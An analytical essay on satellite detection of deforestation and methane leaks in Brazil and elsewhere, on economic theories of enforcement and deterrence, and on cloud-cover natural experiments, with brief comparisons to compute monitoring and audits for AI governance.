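# Monitoring without enforcement: what satellite environmental monitoring shows and what it means for AI oversight

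## The steps between detecting a violation and stopping it

Satellite environmental monitoring is the regular use of images and measurements from orbit to detect violations of environmental rules. Brazil has used it against illegal deforestation in the Amazon since 2004. Newer systems cover forests across the tropics and, since 2023, large leaks of methane, a potent greenhouse gas. All of them produce alerts, which are notices of a possible violation at a given place and time. An alert alone does not stop anyone from felling trees. Somebody has to receive it, establish what happened, find the person responsible and impose a penalty they cannot ignore, unless the prospect of being caught and penalized is enough to keep people within the rules.

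The conditions under which detection leads to compliance now matter beyond forests and gas fields. Researchers and governments want to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, by tracking the computing power behind it and having outsiders examine AI systems. Brazil is a good place to start because its system is old, its rules are public, and readers can follow a single clearing from the first image to the last appeal.

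### One clearing in the Amazon

Suppose a rancher in the state of Pará fells 50 hectares of forest to make pasture. Such clearing is common. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), an economic study of Brazil's alert system, reports that pasture makes up 63% of all cleared land in the region. The clearing is also very likely to be illegal. Every clearing needs official authorisation, and a private landowner in the Amazon may clear at most 20% of a property. Officials told the three economists that more than 90% of clearings over the previous two decades had broken the law. Suppose also that these 50 hectares lie in the property's "legal reserve", the part the owner must keep as forest.

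The next satellite to pass over in clear weather photographs the gap in the forest. Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) runs the alert system, DETER. Pesquisa FAPESP (2019), a Brazilian science magazine, reported that DETER relied on a NASA sensor in its early years and could detect only clearings larger than 25 hectares. DETER now uses sharper cameras on Brazilian and Sino-Brazilian satellites. TerraBrasilis (2024), INPE's data portal, gives the current minimum as 3 hectares, while Pesquisa FAPESP put it near 1, and the rancher's clearing is well above both.

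People, rather than software, do most of the detecting. *Beyond the reporting of disturbed areas* (Leal Filho et al., 2026) describes how trained interpreters examine the day's images by eye and outline each new disturbance. A second team audits the outlines, and INPE sends them to the enforcement agencies. *Configuration Assessment of Deter-RT* (Reis, Doblas and colleagues, 2025) reports that every DETER system in operation in August 2025 still relied on visual reading of optical images. The agencies get the data a few days before the public does.

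DETER's optical cameras cannot see through cloud, which covers much of the Amazon from December to March. INPE ran an automatic radar system, which is far less sensitive to cloud, from late 2021 until August 2024, and is still developing its successor. DETER also puts speed and a low rate of false alarms ahead of completeness, so Brazil takes its official deforestation figures from PRODES, a slower and more careful annual survey. Leal Filho et al. describe one area where DETER detected the first three clearings in February 2023 and the rest by May. PRODES detected them only in late August, which was soon enough for statistics but too late to be of much use to an officer trying to stop the clearing.

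The alert goes to the federal parks agency, the environment departments of the Amazon states, and IBAMA, the federal environmental enforcement agency, which must then decide whether to send anyone. DETER's Amazon alerts covered 2,874 square kilometres in the twelve months to July 2026, according to Almeida (2026) of INPE. That was the lowest figure in the series, but it is still nearly twice the area of Greater London, in patches scattered across a forest region of some 4.2 million square kilometres. In its management report for 2025, IBAMA (2026) counted 1,122 orders for field operations that year, for the whole country and every kind of environmental offence, so it has to choose which alerts to act on. In the first two phases of Brazil's anti-deforestation plan, it prioritised clearings of more than 100 hectares, and under that rule our 50 hectares might have waited a long time.

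If a team does go, it has to work out who is responsible. Land titles in the Amazon are insecure, and some people clear public forest in order to claim it. But a rancher who has cleared land for pasture means to stay there, and Assunção and colleagues point out that this gives officers a fair chance of finding the offender even after the trees are down. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 6.514, de 22 de julho de 2008* (2008), the decree that governs environmental penalties, also requires officers to gather all possible proof of what happened and who did it, including the coordinates of the land.

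IBAMA can now do some of this remotely. Its analysts match clearings to names by comparing satellite images from different dates with rural property records, in which owners declare their holdings. IBAMA reported that its main remote operation produced 1,216 infraction notices and 1,271 embargoes in 2025, covering about 172,500 hectares. All of its operations together embargoed about 512,000 hectares. Agostinho, who headed the agency, presented remote embargoes as a tool for both public and private land. If IBAMA cannot identify the owner, it can still embargo the land and publish the notice in the official gazette.

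### Fines, embargoes and seized machinery

The most common sanction is a fine. The decree sets it at R$5,000 per hectare for clearing in a legal reserve, so our rancher would owe R$250,000. Unauthorised clear-cutting outside the reserve costs R$1,000 per hectare. The fine doubles if the offender used fire or the offence affects Indigenous land, and no single fine may exceed R$50 million.

An embargo bans use of the cleared land, except for subsistence farming. It applies only to the place where the offence occurred, and it stays until the owner produces documents that put the matter in order and the authority agrees to lift it. Much of the pressure on the owner comes from lenders and buyers. An embargo obstructs the owner's access to rural credit. IBAMA also publishes a list of embargoed areas, with the names of those it has penalised, and the federal government's website, gov.br, describes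 the list as a way for companies to check whether a supplier has broken environmental law. Anyone who buys or transports produce from listed land risks a fine of R$500 per kilogram or unit. The government still uses embargoes. On 1 December 2026, it announced that it would embargo burnt areas of the Amazon to prevent their exploitation, as Agência Brasil's *Amazônia* (2026) reported.

But somebody also has to monitor the embargo, because cattle can still graze on embargoed pasture. In 2025 IBAMA ran two operations to look for such cattle, and seized animals from owners who had ignored earlier notices to remove them.

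Seizing equipment penalizes offenders immediately. Officers who find tractors, chainsaws or trucks at a clearing may take them, and may destroy them on the spot if they have no practicable way to move and guard them. Tractors are expensive and owners remove them once the trees are down, so officers can seize them only if they arrive while the clearing is still going on. A fine or an embargo can still be imposed months later. Before DETER, IBAMA relied on its own intelligence and on tips to a telephone hotline, and its officers often arrived too late to do more than impose one of these. DETER at first produced a map of alerts only every two weeks, but from 2011 INPE supplied IBAMA with new data every weekday.

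A fine then goes through an administrative procedure that Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, treats as a key factor in tackling illegal deforestation. A rancher who is fined has 20 days to contest the fine, or can settle by paying immediately at a 30% discount, paying in instalments, or converting the fine into environmental services. If the rancher contests it, the authority is supposed to rule within 30 days, but missing that deadline has no effect on the case, and an appeal may follow. The case lapses if no one acts on it for more than three years.

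Much of the money due in fines may be lost at this stage. In 2025, IBAMA imposed R$3.68 billion in fines and concluded settlements worth R$50.9 million, some to be paid in instalments and some through environmental projects. These figures do not give a collection rate, because the settlements may concern fines from earlier years and leave out money that IBAMA recovered by other routes. Still, a fine that a rancher expects to contest for years is likely to deter him less than the immediate loss of a tractor.

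### Detection, capacity and will

The story above contains at least three separate things that people often group together as "monitoring and enforcement", and a country can have any of them without the others.

INPE supplies the ability to detect, through cameras, interpreters and a daily set of outlines. Enforcement capacity means the staff, money, legal powers and access that an agency needs to investigate a violation and impose a consequence that holds. In Mongabay's *We're getting back on track* (2025), Agostinho said that IBAMA did not have enough people to inspect all the sawmills in the Amazon. The agency instead checked them from headquarters, through its timber-tracking system, and found 100,000 truckloads of illegal wood. Better detection can thus help a small staff cover much more ground, but some enforcement, such as seizing a tractor, still requires people on site.

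Political will is the readiness of those who control enforcement to use it, including against powerful people. Ferreira, in a dissertation at the University of Brasília, found that IBAMA's sanctioning process weakened badly between 2020 and 2022, as the numbers of fines and decided cases both fell markedly. DETER kept issuing alerts throughout, so a shortage of detection cannot explain the drop.

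It is harder to say whether such an episode is a failure of will or of capacity, because one tends to turn into the other. Assunção and colleagues noted that the Brazilian government's original budget proposal for 2020 would have cut funding for environmental monitoring and enforcement by up to half. A government that does not want enforcement can stop funding it, and after a few years the agency really is unable to act. A government that wants enforcement can also build the capacity for it. In 2025 IBAMA's helicopter fleet grew from five to seven, and the agency began to draw on a grant of R$825.7 million from the Amazon Fund, the largest in the fund's history, to strengthen enforcement against deforestation.

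### Two other alert systems

GLAD alerts are named after the Global Land Analysis and Discovery laboratory at the University of Maryland. Software compares each new image from the US government's Landsat satellites with older images of the same place, in squares 30 metres across, and flags any that have lost their tree cover. If later images show the same loss, the system marks the alert as confirmed. The alerts appear on Global Forest Watch, a free website where anyone can subscribe to alerts for a chosen area. Global Forest Watch's *Use of GLAD Alerts Led to 18% Reduction in Deforestation* (2021) mentions rangers in Uganda, civil society groups in Madagascar, environmental police in Brazil and Indigenous communities in Peru among the people who use satellite data in this way. Some of them can make arrests, while others can do little more than complain to the authorities. Unlike DETER, which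 INPE built for IBAMA, GLAD has no designated recipient, so an alert may go unread if nobody has subscribed to that area.

The UN Environment Programme's International Methane Emissions Observatory launched the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) in 2023. Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths, which instruments in orbit can measure. Some of these instruments scan wide regions for unusual concentrations, and others can trace a plume to a single site. Analysts check the results with help from machine learning, and the observatory then notifies the government concerned and, where it can, the company. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, guidance that the International Energy Agency (IEA) wrote with the observatory, describes what should happen next. An official takes charge of the notification and contacts the likely operator,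 the operator finds the source and fixes it or plans a repair, and the official verifies the answer and records the event. The guidance allows 30 days for this process in the most urgent cases and 90 days in the least urgent. It is not binding, and most notifications in 2025 received no response. The IEA urges governments to give their officials clear legal authority to demand a reply and a repair, which suggests that some officials lack it.

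### Compute monitoring and model audits

"Compute" here means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, a model learns from large amounts of data. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, and engineers measure the work in "floating-point operations", the individual calculations the chips perform. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is an attractive target for regulation. Chips are physical objects that can't be copied as easily as data or algorithms, a handful of firms control key steps in making them, and a big data centre is hard to hide.

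Compute monitoring means tracking who holds AI chips and what large computations they run, in order to check compliance with AI rules. One example from Sastry and colleagues is a rule that cloud providers and AI developers must report how much compute they use for training. Such a report is equivalent to a deforestation alert in the Amazon, since the regulator learns only that a company has trained a very large model. Sastry and colleagues classify reporting under "visibility" and list measures such as physical limits on how many chips anyone can connect together under "enforcement". Unlike a new clearing in the Amazon, which is nearly always an offence, a large training run may be lawful, so the regulator still has to find out whether the developer broke any rule.

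A model audit is an examination of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, by someone outside the team that built it. Since 2023, for example, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly audit from an independent auditor, who calculates whether the tool selects or scores people differently by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary. This kind of audit goes further along the sequence than a compute report, because it examines how the system treats people and everyone knows from the start which employer is using it. It stops before the sanction, because although the city can fine an employer for skipping the audit, the audit law does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly.

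## What theory predicts when violations are seen but not punished

An official can ignore a deforestation alert, a methane notification or a damning audit. How much this weakens a rule depends on what people expect to happen to them if they break it. Economists have been modelling that expectation since the 1960s.

### The violator's calculation

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence, on this view, when they expect to be better off than if they spent their time and money on something else. Suppose an offence brings an income Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing a sum f. The expected utility of the offence is then

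p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U stands for how much the offender values a given income. A higher p or a higher f makes the total smaller, so fewer people should offend. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder and robbery, and environmental economists took it over with few changes. In the simplest model that Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, sets out, a firm complies if doing so costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection.

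Becker defined p as the share of all offences that end in a conviction. That one number covers detection, investigation, prosecution and the verdict. It is convenient for a general theory of crime, but a new satellite improves only detection, so here it helps to split p into its parts:

- b is the gain from a violation.
- d is the chance that monitoring detects it.
- a is the chance that someone acts on the alert.
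- s is the chance that the sanction, once someone has acted, is carried through.
- F is the size of the sanction.
- R is the loss from publicity alone, such as customers who leave. The violator suffers it whether or not any authority acts.

A self-interested actor complies when

d × (a × s × F + R) ≥ b

The left side is the violator's expected loss, and Becker's p equals d × a × s. The formula assumes that violators know these odds, that they care about the average outcome, not risk, and that the public hears of every violation the monitors detect.

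Here is an invented example, in which a violation is worth 100 and the sanction is 1,000.

| | d | a | s | R | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Better detection | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Officials also act on half of alerts | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Half of sanctions also hold | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 237.5 |
| Better detection plus publicity, with a and s back at the start | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 120 | about 116 |

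The violator complies only in the last two rows, where the expected loss exceeds 100. Near-perfect detection alone raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.9, and perfect detection would raise it to 2. Detection starts at 0.5, so it can at most double, whereas the share of alerts that officials act on could rise fiftyfold.

Detection still matters, because it can determine whether the violator complies once enforcement improves. If officials act on half of the alerts and half of the sanctions hold, the violator complies only if d is at least 0.4. An extra point of detection is then worth 125 times as much to the regulator as it was at the start.

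The "better detection" row may even overstate the benefit, because it assumes that officials still act on 2% of alerts when the number of alerts nearly doubles. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 violations a year and the agency has the staff to deal with ten. If the detection rate rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the number of alerts rises from 500 to 950, but the share acted on falls from 2% to about 1%. Ten violators in every 1,000 still face action, so the expected loss stays at 1. Better detection would still help if it saved officers time on searching or let them penalize people without a visit, as IBAMA does with its remote embargoes.

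Publicity alone is enough in the last row. Heyes describes a "third wave" of environmental policy, after direct regulation and market-based instruments, in which governments make information about firms' environmental performance easier to get, in the hope that shame will improve it. But R varies a great deal between violators. A company with a well-known brand may lose a lot from a published alert, while a rancher whose buyers don't ask about violations loses nothing. Some people also comply without calculating whether it benefits them. Heyes reports that when economists estimate how honest reporting depends on enforcement and then set enforcement to zero, their equations still predict some honest reporting.

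### Why larger fines may not help

If officials rarely act, a legislature could try to compensate with a much larger fine. In the example, with detection at 0.95 and the other odds unchanged, the fine would have to rise from 1,000 to about 52,600. Becker took this idea seriously because police and courts cost money, while fines cost society almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely hard.

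Becker also gave reasons to doubt that this would work. For example, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Heyes adds other reasons. The law often caps fines, as Brazil's decree does at R$50 million, and the public may think it unfair to impose a huge penalty on a handful of violators. Nobody can collect more than a firm owns, and some large corporations put their riskiest operations into subsidiaries with few assets for this reason.

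Violators also respond to a larger fine by fighting it. William Reilly, as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. Heyes describes a model by Nowell and Shogren in which firms choose how much waste to dump illegally and how much to spend on contesting penalties. A larger fine makes dumping more expensive, but it also makes contesting the penalty more worthwhile, and in some versions of the model illegal dumping increases. In the formula, the higher F lowers s. Firms can also lower d. In an earlier model by Heyes, companies spend money to make inspection harder, for instance by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector taking samples is less likely to test the dirty one. The equivalent in the Amazon would be to clear forest in patches too small for DETER to detect.

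People with judicial experience have long said that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker quotes Lord Shawness: "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." But the two early studies of American felonies that Becker cited in support measured the chance of *conviction*, which usually had a larger effect than the length of the sentence. They support raising d, a and s together, but provide little evidence about raising d alone, as satellites do. Becker also showed that the claim holds only for people who like taking risks, while people who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment.

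### When acting is also a choice

So far we have treated a as fixed, but it depends on someone deciding whether to act on each alert. Acting places a burden, k, on the enforcer, which may include staff time, a lawsuit or a quarrel with a powerful landowner. It also brings a reward, r, which might be promotion, public credit or the satisfaction of saving a forest. If k is greater than r in every case, the enforcer never acts and a is zero. If publicity causes no loss either, raising d from 0.5 to 0.95 has no effect.

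The case where acting can be worthwhile leads to the "inspection game", a type of problem that game theorists first studied for arms control in the 1960s, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995). *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) sets out a version in which one player chooses whether to violate and the other chooses whether to inspect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. An inspection always uncovers any violation, and the violator is then always penalized. In each box below, the violator's payoff comes first and the enforcer's second.

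| | Enforcer inspects | Enforcer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | b − F, r − k | b, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

Suppose that the sanction exceeds the gain from violating, and the enforcer's reward for catching a violation exceeds the cost of inspecting. If the enforcer always inspected, nobody would violate, and the inspections would waste money. If the enforcer then stopped, everyone would violate, and inspecting would be worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for the enforcer and the potential violator to choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing.

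If a share v of people violate, an inspection earns the enforcer v × r − k on average. If the enforcer inspects a share q of the time, a violation earns b − q × F on average. At those odds both averages are zero, so the violation rate is k/r and the inspection rate is b/F.

In this model, the size of the sanction does not affect the violation rate. With a gain of 100 from violating and a sanction of 1,000, the enforcer inspects 10% of the time. If the legislature doubles the sanction, the enforcer inspects 5% of the time, and people violate as often as before. To reduce violations, the legislature has to make inspections cheaper or more rewarding for the enforcer.

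Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew this conclusion and argued that overlooking it was a common mistake. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given because the weather does not react to umbrellas, but police adjust their enforcement to how drivers behave. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the police like the weather, as Becker's model does when it takes the chance of conviction as given.

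With alerts, the enforcer knows about a violation before deciding whether to act. If the reward exceeds the cost, the enforcer acts on every alert, and a potential violator who foresees this will comply as long as d × s × F is at least b, so the sanction matters again. If the cost exceeds the reward, the enforcer acts on no alerts, and detection is useful only for publicity. Real agencies act on some alerts and not others, because penalizing someone with political connections has a higher cost than penalizing a smallholder. The better the detection, the more the outcome depends on whether enforcers are willing and able to act.

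It is unclear how literally to take the original result. Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated it in *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* Bianco objected that the two sides should meet repeatedly, and Ordeshook objected that the game needed more than two players. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded in another article titled *Crime and Punishment* that the result holds in some situations and fails in others.

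Rauhut and Junker tested the theory on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Over the next 30 rounds, half of them could steal from one another, while the other half could pay to inspect them and earned a reward for each theft they caught. A theft brought the thief 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, thieves should have stolen half the time under both penalties, and the larger penalty should have reduced inspections from 83% to 20%. In the experiment, the larger penalty reduced theft, and it also reduced inspections, though by less. Becker's model leaves out this effect on inspectors.

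### Harrington's puzzle: high compliance with few fines

In the Leipzig experiment, thieves and inspectors changed partners at random, but a regulator deals with the same factories for years and can remember how each behaved. This may make rare fines more effective than they look.

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, began with a puzzle about pollution control in the United States. Firms complied most of the time, even though the EPA usually did not punish the violations it found. When it did pursue a firm, the firm could expect a penalty far below the cost of complying. Heyes repeats Harrington's figures for Connecticut, where in an average year officials issued notices for 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, which is less than $6 per violation when spread across all 800.

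Part of the puzzle may come from bad data. Heyes warns that agencies count a firm as compliant unless someone has shown otherwise, and cites a 1979 US General Accounting Office report, which estimated that only 3% of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits really were. Another early study found that 65% of industrial sources violated their limits at some point, but that they were in violation only 11% of the time. That is still much more compliance than we would expect from the $6 figure.

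Harrington's explanation was that the agency treats firms according to their record. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) give a numerical version in which the agency sorts firms into a good group and a bad group. It inspects firms in the good group 20% of the time. If it finds a violation, it fines the firm 50 and moves it to the bad group, where it inspects firms 50% of the time and the fine is 300. A firm in the bad group that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the good group. Complying costs 200 per period in either group.

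A firm in the bad group that considers only the present period should violate, because the expected fine is 150 and complying costs 200. But a firm that always violates never leaves the bad group. If it gives each period 90% of the weight of the one before, its expected costs total 1,500. If it instead complies while in the bad group and violates whenever it is in the good one, its expected costs fall to about 877. In the long run, it complies roughly 31% of the time and never pays the larger fine. Much of the incentive to comply comes from the prospect of lenient treatment in the good group. If the chance of returning there were only 10%, complying would no longer save the firm money.

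Cason and Gangadharan tested this on 114 students at Purdue University. With the numbers above, a perfectly calculating student would always comply in the bad group and never in the good one. The students complied 63% of the time in the bad group and 11% in the good one, so they responded to the incentive, but less sharply than the model predicts.

Another possible explanation, suggested by Heyes and Rickman in *Regulatory dealing* (1999), is that agencies overlook violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose a firm has two plants, each plant would cost 15 to bring into compliance, and the maximum penalty is 10 per plant. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm will pay 20 in penalties and clean up neither plant. If the agency offers to overlook one plant in return for compliance at the other, the firm will pay 15 for the cleanup and save 5. Raymond (1999)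 showed that Harrington's result may not hold if firms differ and the agency does not know their costs.

The evidence that escalation matters has since become stronger. The EPA imposes high fines on repeat offenders and can designate a plant a "high priority violator". In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated a model of how plants and the regulator respond to each other under this system. They calculated that damage from air pollution would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same fines overall. To hold the damage constant without escalation, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519%. Both figures come from simulations using a model fitted to data on real plants, and no one has tested these changes in practice.

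Harrington's argument implies that a low rate of fines does not by itself show that enforcement has failed. An agency that fines 3% of the violators it knows about may have given up, or it may be keeping most of them compliant with the threat of something worse. To tell which, one has to know what happens to violators the second and third time. The threat also has to be credible, because firms in the bad group would have no reason to work their way out if they believed that nobody would ever collect the 300.

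### Do states comply because treaties ask little of them?

Scholars of international law have argued over a similar pattern, in which most states seem to keep most of their treaties even though treaties rarely carry serious penalties. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) attributes most failures to causes other than bad faith, such as ambiguous wording, a government's lack of capacity to do what it promised, or social and economic conditions that change faster than expected. If this is right, threats would do little to improve compliance, and clearer rules, technical help and open reporting would do more.

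Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had played little part in it. They rejected the conclusion that enforcement was therefore unimportant, because states choose what to promise. If a treaty limited each country to 100 coal plants when none planned to build more than 90, every country would comply, and an observer might credit the treaty's reporting system even though the treaty had changed nothing. Downs and colleagues call an agreement "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Shallow agreements need no enforcement, so we cannot infer from a high compliance rate across many of them whether states would comply with deep agreements without enforcement.

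In the compliance formula, a shallow treaty has a very small b, so almost any chance of detection is enough to secure compliance. The cases that Chayes and Chayes stress don't fit the formula, which describes someone who could comply and is deciding whether to. Their argument is stronger for a company that doesn't know one of its valves is leaking methane. The company hasn't decided whether to comply, and an alert may be all it needs to fix the leak, particularly if it can sell the gas it saves. The argument of Downs and colleagues is stronger for a rancher who has hired a crew and a tractor to clear 50 hectares, because the rancher is clearing the land knowingly and would give up good pasture by complying.

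Overall compliance rates will not settle the dispute. Chayes and Chayes themselves hold that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with treaties, and that "states usually comply" and "states cheat when it suits them" are more rival working assumptions than findings. Better evidence would come from cases where a rule was burdensome to follow and monitoring improved while the penalties stayed the same.

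### "After detection, what?"

A domestic agency at least has the legal power to fine a factory. Two states that have signed an arms control treaty usually have no authority above them, so if one cheats, the other has to respond itself.

Fred Iklé studied this problem at RAND, an American research organisation, when much of the disarmament debate was about how to detect cheating. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He made the question the title of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, *After Detection—What?* (1961).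 Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, still regarded that question as the fundamental one about compliance with arms control.

World opinion corresponds to R in the formula, and the other three to the sanction. Restoration is a weak deterrent. If a violator can lose no more than it gained, F equals b, and the expected loss is b multiplied by the chance that the other side detects the violation and responds effectively. Unless that chance is 100%, the expected loss is smaller than the gain, so the violator still expects to gain by cheating. To deter a government that might get away with it, the injured country has to threaten more than restoration or rely on the violator's fear for its reputation.

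But much of the burden of carrying out such a threat falls on the injured country. It has to pay for new weapons, and its leaders have to persuade voters and allies that the violation was real and serious, possibly by revealing evidence they would prefer to keep secret. A strong response may also destroy a treaty that still restrains the other side in most respects, or start a crisis worse than the violation. These burdens are what k represents in the inspection game, and they apply equally to the treaties some people now propose for AI. When they outweigh what the injured country stands to gain, it may do nothing even if it has photographs of the missiles, and a rival that expects this has little reason to fear detection.

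## Natural experiments: when monitoring changed behaviour

In the Amazon, comparing places with more and less enforcement is a misleading way to test whether it works, because IBAMA sends its officers where people are cutting down the forest. Municipalities with many fines therefore tend to have a lot of deforestation, which could be mistaken for evidence that fines achieve nothing.

A natural experiment is one way to avoid the problem. In place of random assignment, it uses cases where monitoring or enforcement differed by chance or for other reasons unrelated to the number of violations. Researchers have used differences created by clouds, national borders, wind direction and the calendar of an American air-quality programme.

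### Clouds over the Amazon

*DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023; previously a 2019 working paper) uses cloud cover as a natural experiment. DETER's cameras cannot detect clearings under cloud, so INPE issues no alert and IBAMA is less likely to send anyone. Cloud cover doesn't depend on IBAMA's priorities, so it reduces enforcement in some municipalities and years more or less at random.

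The study covers 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. No record exists of where IBAMA's officers went, so the economists counted deforestation fines instead. Officers who find an illegal clearing nearly always issue a fine, even if they also seize equipment, so the number of fines gives a fair idea of how often they turned up, even if the fines went unpaid. The deforestation figures come from the annual PRODES survey, which uses the clearest dry-season images and so picks up many clearings that DETER missed.

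The estimate has two stages:

Fines this year = β × DETER cloud cover this year + controls

Deforestation next year = δ × predicted fines this year + controls

The "predicted fines" in the second equation come from the first equation, so the second stage uses only the differences in enforcement that clouds and the controls explain. Both stages compare each municipality with itself in other years, after removing changes that affected the whole region. The one-year delay allows time for people to notice that officers are around and change their plans.

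A ten-percentage-point rise in cloud cover reduced the average number of fines by 5.6%. Using this cloud-driven variation in enforcement, Assunção and colleagues estimate that raising monitoring and enforcement by half cuts a municipality's deforestation by 25% on average. When they compared fines and deforestation directly, without using the clouds, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero, as one would expect if officers go where the clearing is.

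Many people know a different figure from the 2019 working paper, in which Assunção and colleagues calculated that halving monitoring and enforcement would raise deforestation by 44%. This is compatible with the 25% figure, which is the fall in deforestation from increasing enforcement. The two estimates also scale deforestation differently, using a natural logarithm for the 44% and a similar function that can handle zeros for the 25%. The published article still includes the coefficient behind the 44% as an alternative estimate, though it falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Applying the main published estimate to a halving of enforcement gives a rise in deforestation of about 30%, which is probably the better number to quote.

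These numbers are all imprecise. The 95% confidence interval implied by the standard error for the 25% reduction runs from about 2% to about 50%. When the economists allowed for unmeasured shocks shared by municipalities in the same state, the result was significant only at the 8% level, although they note that this may be too cautious because Amazon states are so large. Clouds are also a fairly weak predictor of fines. Economists prefer a score above 10 on the standard test of predictor strength. The main estimate scored 10.1, and five of the seven robustness checks scored slightly below 10.

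The method also fails if clouds affect deforestation in some way other than through enforcement. Cloudy years are often wet, for example, and mud may keep tractors out of the forest or change what farmers can grow. The economists therefore controlled for rainfall, temperature and clouds that hid land from PRODES.

A more convincing check uses the years before DETER. If mud were responsible, clouds should have been linked to more deforestation in those years too. NASA's cloud data show no such link in 2003 or 2004, and in 2002 the link was negative. From 2006, when DETER was running, cloudier years consistently led to more deforestation the year after. Future cloud cover also doesn't predict present fines or deforestation, so a slow trend that happens to affect cloudy places is unlikely to explain the pattern.

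### What clouds take away

Clouds over a municipality prevent both the alert and the visit that would have followed. The study therefore measures the effect of enforcement guided by alerts, and it does not show what an alert would have done in a place where IBAMA had nobody to send. In the compliance formula, clouds lower *d*, the chance of detection, in a setting where the agency acts on many of its alerts.

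We can get closer to the effect of detection by leaving fines out of the estimate and relating cloud cover directly to deforestation. Ten percentage points more cloud cover in one year led to roughly 5% more deforestation in the next. But this estimate also comes from a decade when IBAMA used the satellite alerts, and the formula implies a much smaller effect where officials ignore them.

The study also doesn't establish why enforcement worked. Ranchers may have stopped clearing because they expected IBAMA to catch them, or officers who arrived sooner may have seized more tractors, leaving the owners unable to clear as much the following year. Assunção and colleagues think both effects contributed, but they cannot separate them. The embargoes that IBAMA now issues remotely, from its headquarters, might deter people but don't take away their tractors, so we shouldn't assume they work as well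 as the visits did.

Enforcement does not seem to have merely moved the clearing elsewhere. In the working paper, Assunção and colleagues found that deforestation also fell in neighbouring municipalities. They plausibly suggest that this is because DETER monitors the whole Amazon and clouds move, so ranchers cannot count on anywhere nearby being safer. They also found no sign that enforcement reduced farm output, though their data leave out informal producers, who may have suffered most.

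The economists went on to simulate the Amazon without any enforcement, and here I would trust the direction more than the size.

From 2007 to 2016, people cleared 69,500 square kilometres. The simulated total is 338,000 with no fines, and 279,000 if fines had stayed at their level of 2002 to 2004, before DETER. Assunção and colleagues present the second figure as a guide to DETER's contribution. But fines rose after 2004 partly because the government's new plan also brought police and army operations against illegal clearing. The simulation also extrapolates from an estimate based on fairly small differences in cloud cover to a world without enforcement.

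Still, the policy was cheap enough that the exact size of its effect may not matter much. If we count the entire budgets of IBAMA and INPE as its cost, the simulation implies a cost of $0.69 per tonne of carbon dioxide emissions avoided. Even if the simulation overstated the benefit tenfold, the cost would be about $7 a tonne.

Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025), in *DETERring more than Deforestation*, applied the cloud method to violence in the same 521 municipalities. Enforcement could reduce violence by leaving people less illegally cleared land to fight over, or increase it by pushing those who lose their income into other crimes. The economists estimate that enforcement through DETER prevented about 1,477 homicides a year, 15% fewer than would otherwise have occurred, although the average homicide rate in Amazon municipalities still rose by 57% between 2006 and 2016. Their main measure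 also includes suicides and deaths of undetermined intent, because Amazon records often misclassify killings, but they report that the result holds with other measures. A satellite image alone seems unlikely to prevent a murder, so the finding fits the view that clouds mainly kept officers away.

### Brazil's border before and after 2014

Year-to-year variation in cloud cover is of little use for learning what happens when a government loses interest in enforcement. *National Borders and the Conservation of Nature* (Burgess, Costa and Olken, 2023) studies this by comparing forest just inside Brazil with forest just outside it.

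Brazil's Amazon border is 12,800 kilometres long and touches seven other countries. Burgess and his co-authors used Landsat images, which record tree cover the same way on both sides, to measure how sharply deforestation changed at the border. They concentrated on land within 27 kilometres of it. If soil, slope and access to markets change only gradually across the border, a sudden jump in deforestation must come from something that stops there, such as national policy.

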